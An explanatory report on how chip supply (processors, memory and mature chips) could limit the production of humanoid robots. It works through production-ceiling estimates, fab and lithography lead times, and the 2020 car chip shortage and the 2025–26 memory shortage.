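# Chips and other hardware limits on the spread of robots and fabrication machines

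## Why robots spread more slowly than software

A general-purpose robot is a robot of any shape that its owner can set to many different manual tasks. Humanoids are robots with a roughly human form, which lets them use spaces and tools made for people. Fabrication machines, such as 3D printers, make many kinds of object from digital designs. A company can copy the AI model that runs a robot to a thousand computers in moments, but somebody has to build each robot. Electrek's *Tesla pushes Optimus V3 reveal later this year* (2026) reports that Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, has 10,000 unique parts, none of which had been mass-produced when chief executive Elon Musk described the problem to investors in April 2026.

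Every running copy of an AI model needs a processor and memory, in a data centre or inside the robot, so software has a hardware limit too. But data centres already hold millions of AI processors, and their owners can switch them to a better model soon after it comes out. The stock of robot bodies that could use better software is tiny. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that makers built roughly 16,000 humanoids in 2025. If robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, orders would jump and the factories would need years to catch up.

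### The weakest link

A robot that lacks one gearbox is no use to anyone, however good its other parts are. Musk's version of the point was that Optimus production would move "as fast as the least lucky, slowest, dumbest part". It can be written as a formula. For each component *i*, let *S* be the world's yearly supply, *a* the share of that supply that robot makers can obtain, and *n* the number that one robot needs. Then

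$$\text{robots per year} \;\le\; \min_i \frac{S_i \times a_i}{n_i}$$

Each component sets a production ceiling of *S × a ÷ n*. The component with the lowest ceiling is the bottleneck, and yearly output cannot exceed that ceiling. The invented example below has three components. One is a reducer, a precision gearbox that turns a motor's speed into the force a joint needs.

| Component | World supply a year | Share robot makers can obtain | Needed per robot | Robots a year it allows |
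|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | 40 million | 5% | 1 | 2 million |
| Reducer | 10 million | 60% | 20 | 300,000 |
| Camera | 6 billion | 1% | 6 | 10 million |

The supply of reducers limits output to 300,000 robots a year, so a new processor factory would not increase it. Doubling the supply of reducers would double output, as would a design that needed 10 reducers per robot instead of 20. If reducer makers expanded tenfold, there would be enough reducers for 3 million robots, but the supply of processors would limit output to 2 million. A part that does not limit output at today's volumes can therefore limit it later, so any claim about whether chips are the bottleneck needs to specify the number of robots.

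For chips, the share *a* may matter more than world supply. The largest contract chipmaker is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). AI processors for data centres took just under 60 percent of the output of its 3-nanometre production lines in 2026, and analysts at SemiAnalysis expect 86 percent in 2027, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026). That would leave 14 percent for phones, laptops and everything else. Even if the capacity of those lines grew by a third over that year, the amount left for other buyers would shrink by more than half.

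The formula assumes a fixed design and no stockpiles. It also leaves out assembly, though the assembly line can be treated as one more component with its own ceiling. These assumptions are reasonable over a single year but less so over ten, because engineers redesign things. Economists use a looser version of the same idea. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that "weak links" will delay the large gains from AI. A desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but its user is nowhere near that much more productive, because a person still has to decide what to compute. In the slides for a talk on the essay, Jones's examples of weak links are the O-ring of the space shuttle Challenger, supply chains during Covid-19, and the machines that the Dutch company ASML builds for chipmakers. In this account, weak links slow growth but don't stop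 it, because people automate them one after another.

### How factories make chips

A company that designs chips may not own a factory to make them. Nvidia, Qualcomm and AMD only design chips. Foundries such as TSMC manufacture them under contract for other companies, while Intel and Samsung both design and manufacture, as ASML's *How microchips are made* explains. A robot maker can therefore design its own chip and still depend on a foundry for every copy. The foundry also wants advance notice. In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said the company now works with customers at least two to three years ahead.

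Wafer processing comes next, and *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023) describes it in order. Workers slice a bar of very pure silicon into discs called wafers and polish them. Machines lay a thin film of material on the wafer and cover it with a light-sensitive coating called photoresist.

Then the wafer enters a lithography machine, which shines ultraviolet light through a blueprint of the circuit. Lenses or mirrors shrink the image and focus it on the coating. This step determines how small the transistors can be. Light with a wavelength of 365 nanometres is enough for simple chips, but the finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light at 13.5 nanometres. Etching then opens channels where the light has drawn the pattern, and a beam of ions may adjust how well parts of the silicon conduct. The factory repeats this cycle for each layer. Modern chips can have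 up to 100 layers, which must all line up to within nanometres. EUV machines print only the most critical layers. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older technology, still print most layers, even on advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*.

In the last stage, packaging, a diamond saw cuts the wafer into individual chips. Each chip goes onto a base that connects it to the rest of the device, with a metal cover to carry off heat. The whole process from design to production takes three to four months, according to Li and ASML, so even a factory with spare capacity can't fill a new order within a week.

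Dust ruins chips, so chip factories, or fabs, do all their wafer work in cleanrooms, where the air is about 10,000 times cleaner than outdoors. A fab's capacity is usually measured by the number of wafers it can start each month. *The chip landscape*, a paper from the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries), points out that this number does not depend on what is printed on the wafers. A 300-millimetre wafer may hold a few dozen large chips or thousands of small ones, and some will not work. *S* in the formula is therefore the yearly number of wafers multiplied by the number of chips on each and by the fraction that work.

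### Logic, memory and mature chips

The OECD's taxonomy, *Chips, nodes and wafers*, sorts semiconductors into logic, memory, analog and other types. For robots, it is more useful to group chips slightly differently, by the production lines that would have to expand.

Logic chips do the computing, and a robot's main processor is one of them. Memory chips, or DRAM, hold the data that the processor is working on, and robots use a low-power kind called LPDDR. The processor and memory together form the on-board computer. Mature chips are cheap chips from older production lines that handle power, sensing and motor control. SemiWiki's summary of the OECD's capacity figures sets the boundary between advanced and mature logic at 20 nanometres. Such numbers once described the size of a feature on the chip but are now closer to generation names. A robot can't be finished if either its processor or its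 motor-control chip is missing, so the weakest-link calculation has to count each kind of chip separately.

Supply differed sharply between the three kinds of chip in 2026. A senior TSMC executive admitted in September that the company could not meet all its customers' demand for chips, and memory was short worldwide. Mature chips were mostly easy to get. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), from July, Wei called demand for them "not that strong" outside specific areas. He named two such areas, power-management chips and image sensors, and a robot that runs on a battery and sees through cameras needs both.

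### Why new capacity takes years

A chip factory is very expensive and close to useless until it is complete. In early 2025 Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte, which builds chip factories, put the cost of a big one at more than $20 billion, including $4 billion to $6 billion for the building, according to Semiconductor Digest. Most of the rest goes on machines. A plant may hold 2,000 of them, and each wafer has to pass through the whole sequence, so a plant with lithography machines but no etching machines produces nothing. Manufacturers therefore have to add capacity a whole factory, or a large section of one, at a time. These additions are also getting more expensive. TSMC said in January that 2-nanometre capacity costs substantially more per thousand wafers a month than 3-nanometre capacity, and that the next generation will cost more again. Lapedus, in *Foundryecosystem Report*, dismisses the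 usual $20 billion figure for a leading-edge factory and suggests $55 billion or more, with Musk's plans for a giant plant in Texas in mind.

Blaschitz counted about 20 months from permits and design to the first wafers for a very large chip plant in Taiwan, 34 months in Europe and 38 in the United States. He credited Taiwan's lead mainly to experience, since its builders do this every day and need less detailed drawings. Reaching full output takes longer. TSMC (2026) told analysts in April that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to bring up to volume, or three to five years in all. For a new production process, the company's figure is five to seven years from the start of development. Denain and Rivière estimate that a robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries.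 If construction of both kinds of plant began on the day of a demand shock, the Chinese robot factory would be finished years before the chip factory reached full output.

Investment in chip factories thus raises output only much later. TSMC raised its 2026 investment budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion, from $40.9 billion spent in 2025, yet Wei expected that year's spending to add little to output in 2026 and only marginally more in 2027, according to TrendForce (2026). Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC's A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) reported that the company had nearly 20 chip and packaging plants in development by October. TSMC's caution adds to the delay, because an idle chip factory loses a great deal of money and the company therefore builds to forecasts made with its customers. Its yearly investment did not pass the previous peak until 2025, although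 the AI boom had begun in late 2022. If robot orders jumped without being forecast, TSMC would have planned its factories for other demand.

Chipmakers also have to wait for lithography machines. ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines, which cost about $200 million each, and it shipped 48 of them in 2025. In July, ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity at around 65 machines. It planned to add 30 percent in 2027 and was studying a further 30 percent for 2028, which would bring capacity to about 110 a year. Delivery takes more than a year from the order, according to The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*, although ASML is cutting the time each machine spends in its factory from 22 weeks to 15 or 16. Reuters' *Analysis-ASML extends chipmaking dominance as customers embrace High NA* reported that by September the machines were almost sold out through 2027. In October,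 ASML said it would not fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028. The first phase of its new plant in Eindhoven will be ready in 2029, according to CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026).

It isn't clear how much this holds back chipmakers. TSMC said in July that it foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion. *TSMC fab equipment demand nearly doubles in six months* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported that by then the company's need for new tools had climbed to 1.9 times what it had projected late in 2025, so the July statement may have been too optimistic. But TSMC is a huge customer that orders early, and the shortage probably falls hardest on newcomers, including any robot company that wanted to make its own chips. Chipmakers can also get more from the tools they own. ASML sells upgrades for machines already in the field, and TSMC has been converting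 5-nanometre tools to 3-nanometre work. Lithography machines go on printing for years after delivery, so a shortage of new ones limits how fast chip output can grow but doesn't stop existing production.

### Price rises, queues and ceilings

People use the word "shortage" for three situations that have very different consequences for robots.

When the price of a part rises, anyone willing to pay more can still get it. The price of one type of DRAM rose 75 percent between December 2025 and January 2026 (Wu, Mochizuki and Lee, 2026, *Rampant AI demand for memory fuels deepening supply crunch for chips*). Such a rise affects a product more when the part makes up more of its cost. Memory could soon account for as much as 30 percent of the parts bill of a cheap smartphone, and several Chinese phone makers have cut their shipment targets. By contrast, if a hypothetical $30,000 robot contains $500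 worth of chips, doubling the price of the chips makes the robot cost less than 2 percent more. Its maker can therefore outbid the phone maker, which raises the share *a* in the formula without any new factory. Outbidding data centres is harder, since their owners also pay a great deal for each chip.

A buyer in a queue will get the part, but only after other buyers have had theirs, though the price may not have changed much. Orders for EUV lithography machines work this way. ASML now asks for down payments that are "enough to hurt" if a customer cancels, and it is holding off on orders for 2029 and 2030 to avoid promising everything to the customers who ask first, according to Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026).

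An absolute ceiling is the most robots that could be built in a given period, whatever price makers paid for parts. Setting *a* to 1 in the weakest-link formula gives this ceiling for a component, because it assumes that robot makers buy the entire world supply. Supply problems will limit real output well below that point. A part can still be ruled out as a bottleneck if its absolute ceiling is far above any plausible number of robots, at least if robot makers need only a small share of the supply.

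All three can be short-run or lasting. A short-run limit ends once new plants open, and high prices help pay for them. Jones notes that bottlenecks earn high returns, and TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 66.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026. A lasting limit remains after investors have had time to respond, for instance because a government blocks exports of a material or because supply keeps growing more slowly than the demand for robots. The three to five years it takes to build a chip factory are a short-run limit unless each wave of new factories is too small by the time it opens.

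### Doubling time and displacement

Whether each wave is too small depends on growth rates, which can be measured by doubling time, the time it takes for yearly output or the number of machines in use to double. If output multiplies by *g* each year, the doubling time in years is ln 2 ÷ ln *g*. ASML plans to increase its output of new EUV machines by 30 percent a year, which gives a doubling time of about 2.6 years. By Denain and Rivière's figures, humanoid production doubled every 6 months between 2022 and 2025, while production of robotic arms, a mature industry, doubled every 98 months. Going from 16,000 robots a year to a million takes six doublings, or three years at the humanoid pace and 49 years at the pace of robotic arms. Denain and Rivière do not expect the humanoid pace to be a reliable guide, since production started from almost nothing and most buyers so far have wanted the machines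 for research or marketing.

The doubling time of supply also determines how long a shortage lasts. Suppose buyers want four times as many robots as the scarcest component allows, and the supply of that component doubles every two years. If demand stays constant, supply catches up after two doublings, or four years. If supply doubled every six months, it would catch up in one year. If demand doubles faster than supply, the gap widens and the shortage persists.

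Displacement is workers' loss of jobs or tasks to machines. It depends on the number of robots at work, not the number produced each year. A humanoid robot in a university laboratory, for example, displaces no workers. Knowing whether chips are the component that limits robot production, and at what number of robots, therefore doesn't establish how many years that limit would add to a forecast of job losses. Chips might be the bottleneck for a few years and barely change a forecast that runs to 2050, or they might limit production only once robots number in the hundreds of millions, after many of the jobs have already gone.

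## How many chips a million or a billion robots would need

A million humanoids a year would need less than 1 percent of the world's yearly supply of processors, memory or mature chips. A billion a year would need between most of that supply and several times all of it. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) forecasts that makers will ship just over 50,000 humanoids in 2026. Whether there would be enough chips for tens of millions a year is harder to judge, and depends mostly on how much memory a capable robot needs and how much of the supply robot makers can win from other buyers.

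### The chips in a humanoid

According to Xiao (2026), in *How Many Chips Does It Take to Build a Humanoid Robot?*, a humanoid typically contains 1,000 to 2,000 chips, about ten times as many as a conventional industrial robot. Xiao does not break the count down by type, but most of these must be mature chips, since the on-board computer needs only a main processor and a few memory packages.

Many of the other chips are in the joints. *Humanoid Robots in 2026*, from the engineering blog evidenceengineering, reports that a patent from the robot maker Figure AI describes a body with 42 actuators, the motorised units that move the joints. The chipmaker onsemi says each joint's electronics include microcontrollers, power semiconductors, sensors and gate drivers, which switch the power semiconductors on and off. A common motor-drive design has six power transistors. With one microcontroller, one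 gate driver and two sensors, that makes 10 devices per joint and 420 for the body. Cameras, touch sensors, battery management and communications add more.

The few chips in the on-board computer cost more than all the others together. STMicroelectronics' *Humanoid robots* estimates that a typical humanoid has about $600 worth of chips for sensing, control, movement, connectivity and power. The smaller version of Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a ready-made robot computer, costs $1,999 in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's exposure to Asian supply chains for components hits 90%*. Together that is about $2,600, or 10 percent of a $26,000 parts bill. Xiao also puts chips at about 10 percent of parts cost in 2025, and expects 21.3 percent by 2031. At that share, a doubling of chip prices would add about a fifth to the parts bill, so robot makers could absorb a price rise less easily than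 they can now.

### Processors

Jetson Thor comes off TSMC's 3-nanometre lines, the same ones that data-centre processors compete for. To turn wafers into robots, assume that each robot has one main processor with an area of 400 square millimetres, a square 20 millimetres on each side. The number of whole chips that fit on a round wafer of diameter *d* is roughly

$$N \approx \frac{\pi d^2}{4A} - \frac{\pi d}{\sqrt{2A}}$$

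where *A* is the area of one chip. The first term divides the wafer's area by the chip's, and the second subtracts the incomplete chips around the edge. For a 300-millimetre wafer this gives 177 − 33, or about 143 after rounding.

Some of those chips won't work. If defects fall at random with density *D*, the fraction of chips with no defects is $e^{-AD}$, where *A* is the area of a chip. With one defect for every 10 square centimetres, 67 percent of the chips are good, which leaves 96 per wafer. At roughly 100 good chips per wafer, a million robots need 10,000 wafers and a billion need 10 million.

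The number of wafers needed grows faster than the area of the chip. If each robot used one chip of 200 square millimetres, a million robots would need 4,000 wafers. At 800 square millimetres, close to the largest chip that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, they would need some 34,000. Only about 65 chips of that size fit on the wafer, and about 29 of them would work, because a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect.

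The world's chip factories can process roughly a million wafers a month at 7 nanometres or finer, or 12 million a year. The 10,000 wafers needed for a million robots are less than 0.1 percent of that, and a billion robots would take 83 percent. The 3-nanometre lines alone have much less capacity. If they process roughly 1.5 million wafers a year, a million robots would take 0.7 percent of their output and a billion would need almost seven times their output. AI data centres may leave 14 percent of 3-nanometre output for other buyers in 2027, which would be enough for 21 million robots, but only if phones and laptops got none.

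### Memory per robot

Estimates of how much memory a humanoid has differ by a factor of ten. Counterpoint puts the average at 19 gigabytes (GB) in 2026 and 39 GB in 2030, and expects total memory demand from humanoids to rise from 8,300 to 172,000 terabits over that period, Korea JoongAng Daily reported. A terabit is 125 GB, so the totals correspond to about 55,000 robots in 2026 and 550,000 in 2030. The 2026 figure fits Counterpoint's shipment forecast. Some news outlets, including Infobae, printed the totals as terabytes, which would imply more than 400,000 humanoids in 2026.

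Micron, one of the three largest memory makers, expects robots to need far more. Its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said each humanoid would need at least around 200 GB, according to TechSpot's *Micron says robots will keep RAM prices high* (2026). But in the passage Korea JoongAng Daily quotes from the same earnings call, the 200 GB figure describes level 4 cars, which drive themselves without a human ready to take over. Micron's *Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2026), from March, compare a humanoid's computer to that of a high-end level 4 car and put such cars at over 300 GB. At a conference in Seoul in October, a Micron executive said directly that future high-performance humanoids will need about 200 GB of DRAM, according to *布局物理 AI* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

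The 200 GB is a prediction about future robots from a company that hopes to sell memory for them. In *The rise of smarter robots and why memory is becoming their superpower*, Vorhies gives Micron's estimate for typical humanoids as 16 to 128 GB. Counterpoint's 19 GB is near the bottom of that range, perhaps because many of the humanoids sold so far are cheap models for research and display. A robot that can do most manual work may well need more memory than the average robot of 2026, but nobody knows how much more because no one has built one yet.

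### The share of world memory output

TrendForce's *AI Reportedly to Consume 20% of Global DRAM Wafer Capacity in 2026* (2025) cites a Taiwanese newspaper's estimate that world DRAM capacity will be about 40 exabytes in 2026. An exabyte is a billion gigabytes, so a billion robots with 39 GB each would need 39 exabytes. The table also includes the 72 GB that Tesla now plans for its AI5 chip and the 128 GB in the larger version of Jetson Thor.

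| DRAM per robot | Where the figure comes from | Share of 2026 output for a million robots | Share for a billion robots | Robots a year if they took all of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 GB | Counterpoint, 2026 average | 0.05% | 48% | 2.1 billion |
| 39 GB | Counterpoint, 2030 average | 0.1% | 98% | 1 billion |
| 72 GB | Tesla's AI5 chip | 0.2% | 180% | 560 million |
| 128 GB | Larger Jetson Thor | 0.3% | 320% | 310 million |
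| 200 GB | Micron, future humanoids | 0.5% | 500% | 200 million |

Musk called Counterpoint's forecast absurd and wrote that robots would need more memory than every other use on Earth combined, according to Infobae's *La advertencia de Elon Musk* (2026). If each robot had 72 GB, makers would have to build more than 550 million a year for that to be true, even if all other uses stayed at their present level. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Robot RAM Needs 'Will Exceed Everything Else on Earth'* reports a more modest scenario from the analyst Shay Boloor, in which Tesla builds 10 million robots a year with 72 GB each. Those robots would need 720 petabytes, or 1.8 percent of 2026 memory output. Musk and Counterpoint disagree mainly about the number of robots, because even at 200 GB each, the 550,000 robots Counterpoint forecasts for 2030 would need only 0.3 percent of 2026 output.

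Even a small share of the memory supply can be hard to get. Mehrotra said in August that demand for memory was 50 percent above supply, so for now any memory that goes to robots has to come from another buyer. New supply arrives slowly. The estimate relayed by TrendForce puts growth in DRAM capacity at 10 to 15 percent a year, while Micron expected shipments, measured in bits, to grow by a little over 20 percent in 2026. Growth of 15 percent would add 6 exabytes in the first year, enough for 83 million robots at 72 GB each, or 30 million at 200 GB, if robot makers got all of it.

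Memory production would supply fewer robots if they used high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the type used with data-centre processors. HBM delivers data much faster than LPDDR, but a gigabyte of it takes four times as much manufacturing capacity as a gigabyte of standard DRAM. The Micron executive in Seoul predicted that robots would eventually need HBM as their AI models grow. If all 200 GB in each robot were HBM, the world's entire 2026 capacity would be enough for 50 million robots. That is an extreme case, since a designer could use a little HBM for the AI model and LPDDR for everything else.

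### Mature chips

Only a rough estimate is possible for mature chips. The semiconductor industry ships about a trillion devices a year, counting everything from processors to single transistors. If each robot needs 1,500 chips, a million robots would need 1.5 billion, or 0.15 percent of a year's shipments. A billion robots would need 1.5 trillion, or one and a half times a year's shipments.

Counting devices gives a tiny transistor the same weight as a large image sensor, so wafer area is a useful check. If the average mature chip in a robot measures 5 square millimetres, 1,500 of them cover 7,500 square millimetres, or a bit over a tenth of a 300-millimetre wafer. The main processor takes about a hundredth of a wafer, so a humanoid would need roughly ten times as much wafer area for its cheap mature chips as for its expensive processor. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the older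 lines that make mature chips have much more capacity than the advanced ones and don't need EUV machines. But a line for image sensors can't simply switch to power transistors, so one kind of mature chip could run short while the rest were plentiful.

### Where each kind of chip would limit production

Robot makers will not get the whole world supply of any kind of chip. Even AI data centres needed years of enormous spending to reach nearly 20 percent of DRAM capacity in 2026, according to TrendForce. If robot makers got a quarter of that share, or 5 percent, for every kind of chip, the production ceilings would be as follows.

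| Chips | World supply a year | Needed per robot | Ceiling with all of the supply | Ceiling with 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processors, 3-nanometre lines only | 1.5 million wafers | 0.01 wafer | 150 million | 7.5 million |
| Memory at 200 GB | 40 exabytes | 200 GB | 200 million | 10 million |
| Memory at 72 GB | 40 exabytes | 72 GB | 560 million | 28 million |
| Mature chips | 1 trillion devices | 1,500 devices | 670 million | 33 million |
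| Memory at 39 GB | 40 exabytes | 39 GB | 1 billion | 51 million |
| Processors, all lines at 7 nanometres or finer | 12 million wafers | 0.01 wafer | 1.2 billion | 60 million |

On these numbers, chips would first limit production at around 10 million robots a year, about 200 times the output of 2026. Processors would run out first if every robot maker used 3-nanometre chips. But a company can redesign its processor for an older line and accept that the chip will drain the battery faster. Companies have no such choice of lines for memory, so if Micron is right about 200 GB, the memory limit is probably harder to get around. If 39 GB is enough, mature chips would run out before memory.

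The ranking could easily change, because the 5 percent is an assumption, and robot makers might get 2 percent of one kind of chip and 15 percent of another. The ceilings also rise over time. If DRAM supply grows 10 to 15 percent a year, the memory ceilings will double in five to seven years.

Reaching a billion robots in use is also much easier than building a billion a year. TechSpot cites a Morgan Stanley forecast of 930 million humanoids by 2050. If that means robots in use, and makers build them at an even pace from 2026, they would need to build 39 million a year, not counting replacements. Those robots would take 7 percent of 2026 memory output at 72 GB each, or 19 percent at 200 GB. Production would start low and peak late, but memory supply would also have grown by then. TechSpot gives a range of 250,000 to 1.2 million humanoids a year by 2030. Even 1.2 million robots with 200 GB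 each would take 0.6 percent of 2026 memory output.

### Smaller models and less memory

The AI model may not need much memory. The Micron executive quoted by IT之家 says the models in today's robots mostly have 1 to 2 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At two bytes per parameter, such a model fills 2 to 4 GB. A model with 100 billion parameters would fill 200 GB at the same precision, or 50 GB if engineers compressed each parameter to half a byte, which usually makes the model less accurate. Compression can therefore cut memory demand by three-quarters without any new factories.

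Memory speed also limits how quickly a robot can react, because a simple model has to read all its parameters from memory to produce each output. If the model fills *M* gigabytes and the memory delivers *B* gigabytes a second, the robot gets at most *B ÷ M* outputs a second. With memory that delivers 300 GB a second, a 2 GB model can produce at most 150 outputs a second and a 100 GB model only 3. Extra capacity is therefore of limited use to a robot that has to react quickly, unless the memory also gets faster. Musk gave a similar reason for halving the memory of the AI5 chip, arguing that performance depends mainly on bandwidth, which stays the same. The same arithmetic supports Micron's prediction that larger models will push robots towards HBM.

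Engineers can get around part of this. Some models read only a fraction of their parameters for each output, and others plan a whole sequence of movements at once. A robot can also use a large, slow model to choose its actions and a small, fast one to carry them out, and the large model can run outside the robot.

### Running the AI in a data centre

Remote computing lets robots share hardware. Suppose a robot needs 100 GB of memory for its model and 16 GB for its sensors and movement control. With everything on board, it needs 116 GB of LPDDR. If the model runs in a data centre instead, and one copy serves 50 robots at once, each robot's share of the model is 2 GB, and its working data might add 1 GB. Data centres would hold this in HBM, so the 3 GB would take as much manufacturing capacity as 12 GB of ordinary memory. With the 16 GB still on board, each robot would need the equivalent of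 28 GB, about a quarter of the original amount.

The saving in processors is smaller, because the data centre still has to do the arithmetic for every robot. Most of the saving comes from idle time, since a shared processor can serve other robots while one is charging or switched off, and an on-board processor cannot. If each robot works eight hours a day and the shifts are spread evenly around the clock, a third as many processors could be enough. The saving would be much smaller if all the robots worked the same shift, and almost nothing if they worked day and night.

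Running a robot's AI in a data centre also shifts chip demand to a more crowded part of the industry. Jetson Thor does not need CoWoS, the TSMC packaging technique that joins a data-centre processor to its HBM and that Tom's Hardware describes as the main bottleneck in producing those processors. A robot maker that rents remote computing avoids some of the competition for LPDDR but has to bid against AI companies for finished data-centre capacity.

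Delay also limits how much of a robot's computing can move to the cloud. Gasgoo's *A humanoid robot's storage needs match those of ten smart cars* argues that fine manipulation can't be controlled from the cloud because data takes too long to get there and back. If the round trip takes 50 milliseconds, a hand moving at one metre a second travels 5 centimetres before a correction arrives. That is too far for threading a cable or catching a slipping glass, but a robot deciding which box to pick up next can wait half a second. Vorhies divides the work in roughly the same way, with real-time decisions made on board and whole fleets coordinated and trained in the cloud. The robot also needs enough computing of its own to keep its balance and put down its load when the network fails, so remote computing can shrink the on-board computer but can't remove it.

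None of this reduces the number of mature chips, because every motor still needs a controller wherever the AI runs. Designers can reduce the number by using fewer joints. For example, one of Figure AI's patents describes a robot that uses its hips to bend the trunk instead of a separate motor, which saves one actuator out of dozens. Giving up the human form could save far more. In Xiao's comparison, a conventional industrial robot needs only 100 to 200 chips, though it does far fewer kinds of work.

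## Two chip shortages: cars from 2020, robot computers from 2025

An industry can run short of chips even if it uses only a tiny share of world supply. Such a shortage kept carmakers from building millions of vehicles in 2021. Robot makers have faced a milder shortage of memory chips since late 2025, although all the humanoids built in 2026 need less than 0.003 percent of the year's DRAM.

### How carmakers ran out of chips

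When the pandemic closed car factories and showrooms in spring 2020, US car sales roughly halved and carmakers cancelled their chip orders. People stuck at home were buying laptops and game consoles, so chipmakers sold the freed capacity to electronics companies. Car buyers came back in the second half of the year, much sooner than carmakers had planned. By then the chip production lines were full. A chip takes three to four months to make, so even a line that became free immediately could not have supplied carmakers until the following year.

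Carmakers had little claim on those lines. The car industry brought in about 3 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2020, compared with 48 percent from smartphones. Most carmakers got their chips indirectly, in parts such as brake controllers and engine computers. They bought these parts from suppliers such as Bosch, which bought chips from companies such as NXP, which relied on TSMC for part of their production. A US Commerce Department survey found that the median chip user's inventory fell from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than 5 days' in 2021. When a winter storm shut chip factories in Texas and a fire damaged a plant in Japan that year, chip users had too little stock to cover the lost production.

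The missing parts were mostly mature chips, such as microcontrollers that cost a few dollars. In September 2021 the consultancy AlixPartners estimated that the shortage would cut production by 7.7 million vehicles that year and carmakers' revenue by $210 billion, or about $27,000 for each missing vehicle. S&P Global Mobility, which tracks car production, later put the loss higher, at more than 9.5 million vehicles in 2021, over a tenth of a normal year's output, and another 3 million in 2022.

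With $27,000 at stake, a carmaker could have paid $200 for a chip that usually cost $2 and still come out ahead. But the chips being made belonged to buyers who had ordered months earlier, and a laptop chip can't run a car's brakes. Similarly, a robot maker whose chips are a small part of its costs could outbid a phone maker for next year's production, but it couldn't get those chips this month.

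Carmakers coped by building cars with fewer chips. Peugeot went back to needle speedometers in one model, and BMW sold some cars without touchscreens. General Motors parked unfinished vehicles, and by mid-2022 about 95,000 were waiting for parts. Tesla switched to microcontrollers it could still buy and rewrote its software for them within weeks, which few other carmakers had the engineers to do. Many companies put the chips they had into their most profitable models. Because cars were scarce, prices rose, and General Motors reported a record adjusted operating profit for 2021.

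World vehicle production did not pass its 2019 level until 2023, about three years after the shortage began. It recovered partly because chipmakers added capacity and partly because demand for phones and computers slumped in 2022, which freed capacity for other customers.

In late 2025 carmakers ran short of chips again, this time because of a political dispute. Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, makes huge numbers of simple transistors and diodes, many of them worth a few cents. On 30 September the Dutch government took the power to block the company's major decisions because it feared the owner would move technology and production out of Europe. China responded by stopping exports from Nexperia's packaging plant in Dongguan, which finishes most of the chips the company makes in Europe. Within a month, Honda halted a car factory in Mexico. China began to grant exemptions in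 November and the Dutch suspended their order, but the European and Chinese halves of the company kept disputing wafer deliveries. Wafer capacity was sufficient, and nobody had outbid the carmakers. The same kind of dispute could halt production of humanoid robots, since one with 42 joints needs about 250 power transistors to drive them.

### How data centres bid up memory

The memory shortage began with demand from AI data centres rather than with cancelled orders. Wu and colleagues report that four American technology companies increased their investment from $217 billion in 2024 to about $360 billion in 2025 and an estimated $650 billion in 2026, mostly to build these data centres. One rack of 72 Nvidia AI processors holds 13.4 terabytes of memory, as much as 700 average humanoids. All the humanoids built in 2026 need about as much memory as 77 of those racks.

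Samsung, SK hynix and Micron sell nearly 90 percent of the world's DRAM. Over three years they moved most of their investment to HBM, the kind used in data centres, because it normally earns them more. HBM took 19 percent of DRAM wafers in 2025 and was due to take 23 percent in 2026, which left fewer for other kinds of DRAM. Early production problems reduced supply further. Computer Weekly's *Chip makers warn of a looming shortage in DRAM and SSD* reported in November 2025 that only 50 to 70 percent of the circuits on Samsung's newest DRAM wafers worked, compared with the usual 80 percent.

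During 2026 the data centres began to buy ordinary memory as well. AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, need many general-purpose servers, and those use standard DRAM. HBM's share of DRAM revenue fell in the third quarter even though HBM sales had nearly doubled, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*. Server makers have also started to use LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones and robots, to save electricity. Robot makers therefore compete with data centres for the same kind of chip, and Park (2026) reports in *메모리 부족에 옵티머스 '다이어트'…AI6 D램 216→144GB* that they struggle to get enough in time for mass production.

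Big buyers mostly pay contract prices, which they negotiate with the memory makers for regular deliveries. The research firm TrendForce tracks these prices for conventional DRAM (all DRAM except HBM). Its figure for the last quarter of 2025 comes from Evertiq (2026), and its figure for the first quarter of 2026 comes from TrendForce's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026). The later figures are forecasts made shortly before or during each quarter, including the one in TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026). The last column multiplies the midpoints together.

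| Quarter | Rise in contract price | Cost of memory that was $100 in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 45–50% | $150 |
| January–March 2026 | 93–98% | $290 |
| April–June 2026 | 58–63% (forecast) | $460 |
| July–September 2026 | 13–18% (forecast) | $530 |
| October–December 2026 | 10–15% (forecast) | $600 |

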